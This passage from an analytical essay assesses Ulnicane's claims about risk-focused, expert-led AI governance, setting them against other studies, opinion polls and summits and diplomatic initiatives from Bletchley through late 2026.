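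Many of the documents presented the power of a few large companies as part of the problem and public engagement as part of the solution. The International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency, reported that AI experts themselves were saying "we cannot leave AI to just the experts". Cédric Villani, in a report for the French government, proposed a diverse forum where society could decide democratically which forms of AI were appropriate. Researchers at the AI Now Institute wanted affected communities to help design the systems. IPPR, a British think tank, wanted collective debate so that developers would not settle the important questions alone.

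The two studies cannot establish that governments lost interest in the public after ChatGPT arrived, mainly because different kinds of people wrote the documents. The earlier collection includes think tanks, consultancies, civil society groups and advisory bodies, and several of the strongest calls for participation come from them. The 2023 texts at the centre of the later study come almost entirely from governments and the OECD. Civil society groups also strongly demanded participation in their letter to Sunak, but Ulnicane did not count it among the policy documents for 2023.

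The documents also served different purposes. A parliamentary committee or an expert with months to write a report can devote pages to citizens' forums. Officials negotiating a few pages among seven governments, or twenty-nine parties at Bletchley, have to drop whatever one of them will not accept. The earlier writers were also discussing AI in general, when most of their proposals would not burden anyone for years. A fairer comparison would use documents from the same kind of author in both periods, such as the OECD's 2019 AI recommendation and its 2023 reports. The 2021 team itself recommended studying smaller sets of documents and comparing types of organisation.

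In the earlier study, the team distinguished rhetorical frames, which people use in texts to persuade or justify, from action frames, which researchers infer from what officials do. The team studied only rhetorical frames, so a change in wording would not prove a change in practice. Governments that praised public engagement in 2018 may have done little about it, and governments that barely mentioned it in 2023 may have consulted widely at home.

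### The state as mitigator, guarantor and observer

In her later conference papers, Ulnicane examines the roles that governments assign to themselves. She builds on the innovation policy scholars Susana Borrás and Jakob Edler, who distinguish thirteen roles of the state in technological change. As an observer, for example, the state follows trends, while as a guarantor it protects people directly against safety and security risks. As a promoter it champions the technology, as a facilitator it makes it easier for others to develop it, and as an enabler of societal engagement it brings people into the decisions.

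In the 2016–2018 documents, Ulnicane and colleagues found all of these roles except observer, as well as a moderator who arbitrates between competing groups. The list is shorter for recent OECD documents on generative AI, where Ulnicane found that the roles of risk mitigator, safety guarantor and observer dominate. The documents are still not directly comparable, but the result is consistent with her reading of the 2023 texts. She argues that each choice of roles makes some policies look natural and others easy to overlook. For example, an observer might publish an annual survey of AI in hospitals. A lead user, another possible role, might refuse to buy any system that nurses and patients had not helped to specify.

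Her conclusion that the state in these roles reinforces the companies' power does not follow from the labels alone. A safety guarantor that can block a product has far more power over a company than one that only gives advice, and an enabler of public engagement may run a forum that companies ignore. The effect depends on the state's legal powers and its willingness to use them.

In her 2026 conference paper *Power and politics in framing the roles of government in AI policy*, Ulnicane asks why some roles dominate. She distinguishes the economic, political and ideational power of large technology companies and argues that each strengthens the others. The companies exercise their power through lobbying, regulatory capture and funding for academics and non-governmental organisations. She is most interested in their subtler power to make certain ideas seem obvious, such as the idea that social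 problems call for technological solutions.

This could explain why officials who had no wish to favour the companies wrote texts that suited them. It is hard to test, though, because the argument can easily become circular if the wording is treated as evidence of corporate power and then explained by that power. Ten companies attended the Bletchley testing session, which shows that they had access to ministers, but not that they changed any of the wording. To establish influence, a researcher would need successive drafts of the G7 code, records of who met the drafters, and the companies' proposals from before the drafting began.

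## How the claims fare against other studies, polls and later events

### Who set the agenda

Sarah Cheung's study of British policy after ChatGPT, *Generative AI, generating crisis* (2025), reached a conclusion close to Ulnicane's. Using approaches that emphasise the role of ideas, Cheung found that the UK changed how it governed AI in response to a sense of crisis and the framing of AI as a threat to humanity. She sees the ability to set the agenda for digital policy as an emerging form of power, which can lessen the effects of digital technologies or make them worse.

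A study of one country can show that ministers changed both their language and their policy, and in which order, but not what they would have done without the frame, since ChatGPT might have alarmed them anyway. According to *From Turing to Tomorrow*, a history of British AI regulation, people in the UK began to worry about catastrophic risks from AI around 2012, while discussion of regulation concentrated on bias and discrimination. This supports Cheung's case, because the arrival of a chatbot does not explain why ministers chose a summit on catastrophe over one on discrimination. But the same history also limits her finding, because officials changed what they studied and discussed much more than what companies had to do. The government set up an AI Safety Institute and hosted the summit but, unlike the EU, did not regulate the development of frontier models.

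Khanal, Zhang and Taeihagh (2024), in *Why and How is the Power of Big Tech Increasing*, looked at the companies instead. They started from political scientist John Kingdon's theory, which divides policymaking into three streams: the problems people notice, the solutions specialists have ready, and politics, including interest groups and the national mood. Policy tends to change when the three come together. Kingdon treated the streams as largely independent, but Khanal and colleagues argue that large technology companies now act in all three. They also add a technology stream, which these companies dominate.

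Khanal and colleagues summarised the mechanisms on a poster. Companies hire leading researchers and fund academic work, which affects the problems that experts study. They also sponsor journalism, pay lobbyists and finance political actors, and people move between government and the industry. Companies offer governments ready-made tools, which makes a technological solution cheaper and politically easier than the alternatives.

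All this shows how companies could influence policy and where researchers should look for that influence, but not how often it changed a government's decision. In a follow-up, *The rise of Big Tech as super policy entrepreneurs*, Khanal, Zhang and Taeihagh (2026) call their account of the companies an "ideal type", a simplified model for comparison with real cases.

Evidence of access is much easier to find. Tanglis and O'Grady, in *Generative Influence*, report that more than a quarter of all federal lobbyists in the United States now work on AI issues. The figure measures lobbying effort, and some of those lobbyists presumably work against each other. Conflicts between a company and a government are a better test of influence, and companies do not always win them. In 2026 the American government took two actions that companies in control of the agenda would be unlikely to choose. It held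 up the release of Anthropic's Fable 5 model. In June, according to Brookings, President Trump also ordered an end to national security contracts with AI companies that repeatedly limit how the government uses their products.

Araz Taeihagh, one of Khanal's co-authors, had expected more such clashes. In an August 2026 article by NUS, his university in Singapore, he described a "symbiosis" in which governments increasingly use technology companies' tools for their own goals. According to the article, though, states are far from passive, and a public backlash can still block the companies. Symbiosis may explain Ulnicane's findings better than corporate pressure does, because a minister who already wants a chatbot for the tax office is unlikely to ask whether the country needs chatbots, even if no company lobbies her.

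Taeihagh also called the debate "technocratic" and wanted more people to take part in it. His agreement gives Ulnicane's view some support, but it is not fully independent, because both are scholars of technology policy who published in the same journal, *Policy and Society*.

### Whether risk crowded out other questions

Leslie, Ashurst and colleagues argue that much of the discussion at the British summit was about safety testing and unforeseen capabilities, while the deeper questions were who decides how companies deploy AI and who benefits. Researchers can partly test the idea that attention to extreme risks reduces attention to other subjects.

 

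Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested whether narratives about existential risk distract individuals from current harms. According to the review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), they found that people who encountered these narratives became more concerned about catastrophe, but no less concerned about current harms. The same review cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible. Both may be right, because a person can worry about both problems at once, while a two-day summit or a ministry with limited staff has less capacity to address both.

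*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) disputes one version of the distraction argument, which says that talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms by increasing hype and investment. A simpler explanation is that ChatGPT attracted the investment, which then led to the fears. Even if the talk did increase investment, people would not necessarily neglect current harms. The paper treats more favorably the complaint that technology executives resist regulation while advocating self-regulation, since this could well distract from present problems.

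Narratives other than fear of extinction can also narrow a debate. In *The Stories We Govern By*, Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025) compared a text by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns of extinction, with the investor Marc Andreessen's manifesto for faster technological progress and DAIR's research philosophy. They argue that the first camp favours centralised control, the second rejects regulation, and some critics of present harms come to see reform as futile. Because they use only one text for each camp, they can show how such narratives work but not how far the narratives affected policy. The claim about futility also fits poorly with their account of DAIR, whose researchers they describe as believing that communities can reshape or refuse AI. Still, the comparison adds that governments can neglect the question of purpose because they expect AI to bring growth, which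 Ulnicane's contrast between existential and immediate risks leaves out.

Defenders of the Bletchley summit can argue that its narrow remit was an advantage. The OECD already had general principles for AI, and the UN was working on a broader agreement, so the summit did not have to cover everything. A narrow subject can also make agreement easier. CSIS's *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1* notes that all the countries at Bletchley were parties to the Biological Weapons Convention, so they should have been able to agree fairly easily on measures against AI-assisted biological weapons. A specialised body also does not have to limit itself to a narrow list of dangers. Britain's institute has tested models for their effects on society as well as for chemical, biological and cyber risks, according to Opinio Juris' *The UK’s Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* (2025).

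In an emergency, specialists may also have to act within hours, too quickly for a public consultation. Chatham House (2026) proposes giving AI safety institutes formal powers in a crisis, with trigger conditions set in advance and democratic accountability. For example, a parliament could publicly debate when an institute may order a company to shut down a model, and leave the institute to apply the rule. This would answer much of Ulnicane's complaint about expert decisions.

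Dividing the work between specialised and broader forums succeeds only if the broader ones receive comparable attention. The UN did not hold its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance until July 2026, more than two and a half years after Bletchley, and Brookings notes that the Dialogue has a mandate for only one more session. The case for a specialised forum is therefore stronger in principle than as a description of what governments did, since it justifies a separate meeting on catastrophic risks but not a delay in discussing other issues.

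### What the polls can show

Americans report concern about both extreme and ordinary risks. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five random-sample surveys and found more negative than positive views of AI in all of them. In Pew Research Center's June 2026 survey, 52% of adults were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, and 9% were more excited than concerned.

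Roser also cites a September 2026 poll in which Quinnipiac University asked, "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" In response, 73% said they were very concerned (38%) or somewhat concerned (35%). Because the question was worded "could potentially", someone who thinks extinction very unlikely could still choose "somewhat concerned". The result does not show how likely people think extinction is, or whether they are more concerned about it than about losing their jobs.

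People may have learned this concern from prominent scientists and executives. Hoes and Gilardi found that warnings can have this effect. In Pew Research Center's surveys, the share of American adults who were more concerned than excited rose from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023, the year of the pause letter and the extinction statement. But 2023 was also the first full year in which people could try ChatGPT, and Pew asked about daily life, not extinction. The share then stayed between 50% and 52%, even when the American and British governments began to emphasize opportunity more in 2025.

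If people took their views on AI mainly from politicians, supporters of different parties would probably disagree. Pew found a modest gap, with 56% of Democrats and 49% of Republicans more concerned than excited about AI. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found a wider gap on a different question, whether AI's risks are very serious, with 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans saying they are.

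Some answers may hardly reflect a settled opinion. Eileen Yam, a researcher at Pew, told 80,000 Hours that AI is not at the front of most people's minds, and that on some questions around a fifth choose "not sure" when that option is offered. The 73% is probably a mix of people's own worries, worries they learned from others and answers they formed during the call. A worry learned from experts is no less genuine, since most people also learned about the hole in the ozone layer from scientists.

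Experts also differ in what worries them. Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues (2025), in *Governing rapid technological change*, questioned 29 European specialists in 2024. Among first-round participants, 55% chose the concentration of power as a risk to democratic societies and 46% chose disinformation. Several said they worried more about near- and medium-term risks to society than about long-term existential ones.

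The polls make it harder to dismiss extinction as a concern of experts alone. They also lend some support to Ulnicane's doubts about public demand for generative AI, although people can worry about a product and still use it. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact*, 65% said the government had done too little to regulate AI, including majorities of Democrats, independents and Republicans. But wanting more regulation doesn't show what people want AI to do. Poll respondents also answer questions chosen by researchers, and Ulnicane wants the public to help choose the questions.

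### From Paris to Évian

The AI Action Summit of February 2025 is a good test of Ulnicane's claim that governance is narrow and leaves out the public, because its organisers deliberately widened the agenda. France and India co-chaired the summit, which was held in Paris. According to techUK, the British technology trade association, it brought together nearly a hundred countries and more than a thousand participants from business and civil society. They came much closer to debating the purpose of AI than the Bletchley summit had, discussing wider access to AI, individual freedoms, the future of work and how to direct AI towards the public interest.

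Safety advocates thought that Paris had gone too far the other way. *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*, published by the British defence and security think tank RUSI, called the summit a setback for managing global risks. Companies had promised at the previous summit, in Seoul, to publish safety frameworks in time for Paris, but the programme included no follow-up. The focus on opportunity in Paris may have crowded out discussion of risk, much as the focus on risk at Bletchley may have left too little room for purpose.

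The UK and the United States refused to sign the Paris statement. A British spokesperson, quoted in Plexal's *AI Action Summit and AI Fringe*, said the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not sufficiently address harder questions about national security. RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* concluded that a more targeted approach to security risks might be more practical. The wider agenda did not produce broader agreement, though disputes between governments may have mattered more than the number of topics.

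The G7 also changed its emphasis. Lawfare contrasts the G7's 2025 statement on AI and prosperity with the more cautious tone of the Hiroshima process. At the June 2026 summit in Évian, France, leaders discussed regulation, networks and AI infrastructure at a working lunch with executives from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Salesforce and Mistral AI. Brookings calls the invitation to the executives unprecedented. The summit's wider AI discussions covered child safety, supply chains and sharing information about incidents. India, Kenya, South Korea, Brazil and Egypt took part as partner countries.

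The leaders' texts at Évian did not mention the Hiroshima process, which makes its 2023 code look less durable than its drafters hoped. The process did continue, however, and officials had updated its reporting framework in May. Brookings' account places the executives at the lunch and describes no similar arrangement for citizens. This is good evidence that the executives had access, but not that they influenced the texts.

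Governments talked more about opportunity at the Paris and Évian meetings than they had at Bletchley, yet ordinary people still had little direct part. This suggests that a focus on risk is not what keeps the public out. Ulnicane's criticism of who takes part is better supported than the link she draws between the public's exclusion and the language of risk.

The UN came closer to the inclusive process Ulnicane wants. All 193 member states could take part in the July dialogue in Geneva, alongside companies, researchers and civil society, after consultations that drew more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments ranked building up countries' AI capacity first, while most other groups ranked safety first. This is some evidence against the idea that officials impose a concern with safety on a public with other priorities, although people who write to the UN are not typical of the public.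 The co-chairs of the UN's scientific panel also declined to recommend policies, because they thought it would politicise their evidence. They left the political choices to politicians, which Ulnicane says the designers of a governance fix fail to do.

### The return to safety in late 2026

By autumn 2026, extreme risks were central to diplomacy again. On 21 September, Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, published an appeal to keep the most advanced models under human control. Twenty-two leaders from 20 countries had joined by then (President of the Republic of Finland, *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri*, 2026). The leaders called for mandatory testing and a possible international oversight body (Stanciuc, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, 2026). Mandatory testing would give governments more power over companies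 than the voluntary code of 2023 did, but would still leave the public without a direct role.

Two days later, Bengio and the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, briefed a high-level meeting of the UN Security Council. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports that Bengio named concentration of power, catastrophic misuse and loss of control as three major threats. Ulnicane's concern about power was thus part of the discussion of extreme risk, at a meeting where the heads of two of the most powerful companies spoke as experts.

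On 28 October leaders held a virtual meeting to strengthen international cooperation on AI safety. Latvia's president, Edgars Rinkēvičs, raised risks to democracy and to the information people receive, according to Valsts prezidenta kanceleja's *Valsts prezidents uzsver mākslīgā intelekta iespējamos riskus informatīvajai telpai un demokrātijai* (2026). A leader could therefore raise an immediate risk at a meeting about safety. The public took part only through its leaders, as at most such meetings.

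Companies again joined governments on 9 November for the Paris Call for AI safety and security. Teige (2026), in *Finland’s AI Safety Push*, writes that governments, researchers and some of the largest AI companies pledged to test the most powerful models for dangerous capabilities and to share warnings about serious incidents. The signatories also promise benefits, saying in Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) that they want advanced AI to be "safe, secure, useful, and widely available to all". They assume here that people want the technology to spread, an assumption Ulnicane would have people debate.

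On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. His office said Britain would use its G20 presidency in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The G20 includes China, India and Brazil, so the compact would involve a wider group than the G7, and the topic of beneficial use could open a discussion of what AI is for. But the compact is still a proposal, and public participation is not among the four announced topics.

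Burnham has also indicated that international principles should come before a dedicated British AI bill, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). This order matters for Ulnicane's argument because the public may have a say only after governments have settled the main principles. Parliament would debate a bill in public, and campaigners could press for amendments, whereas diplomats usually negotiate a compact in private.

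The specialists on Ojanen and colleagues' panel had considered greater citizen participation, for example through citizens' panels, desirable but less likely to happen. The panel was small, included very few people from industry and was asked about the EU. Its members nevertheless identified a problem that neither the broad agenda in Paris nor the return to safety solved. Many people favour public participation in principle, but few governments have made room for it.
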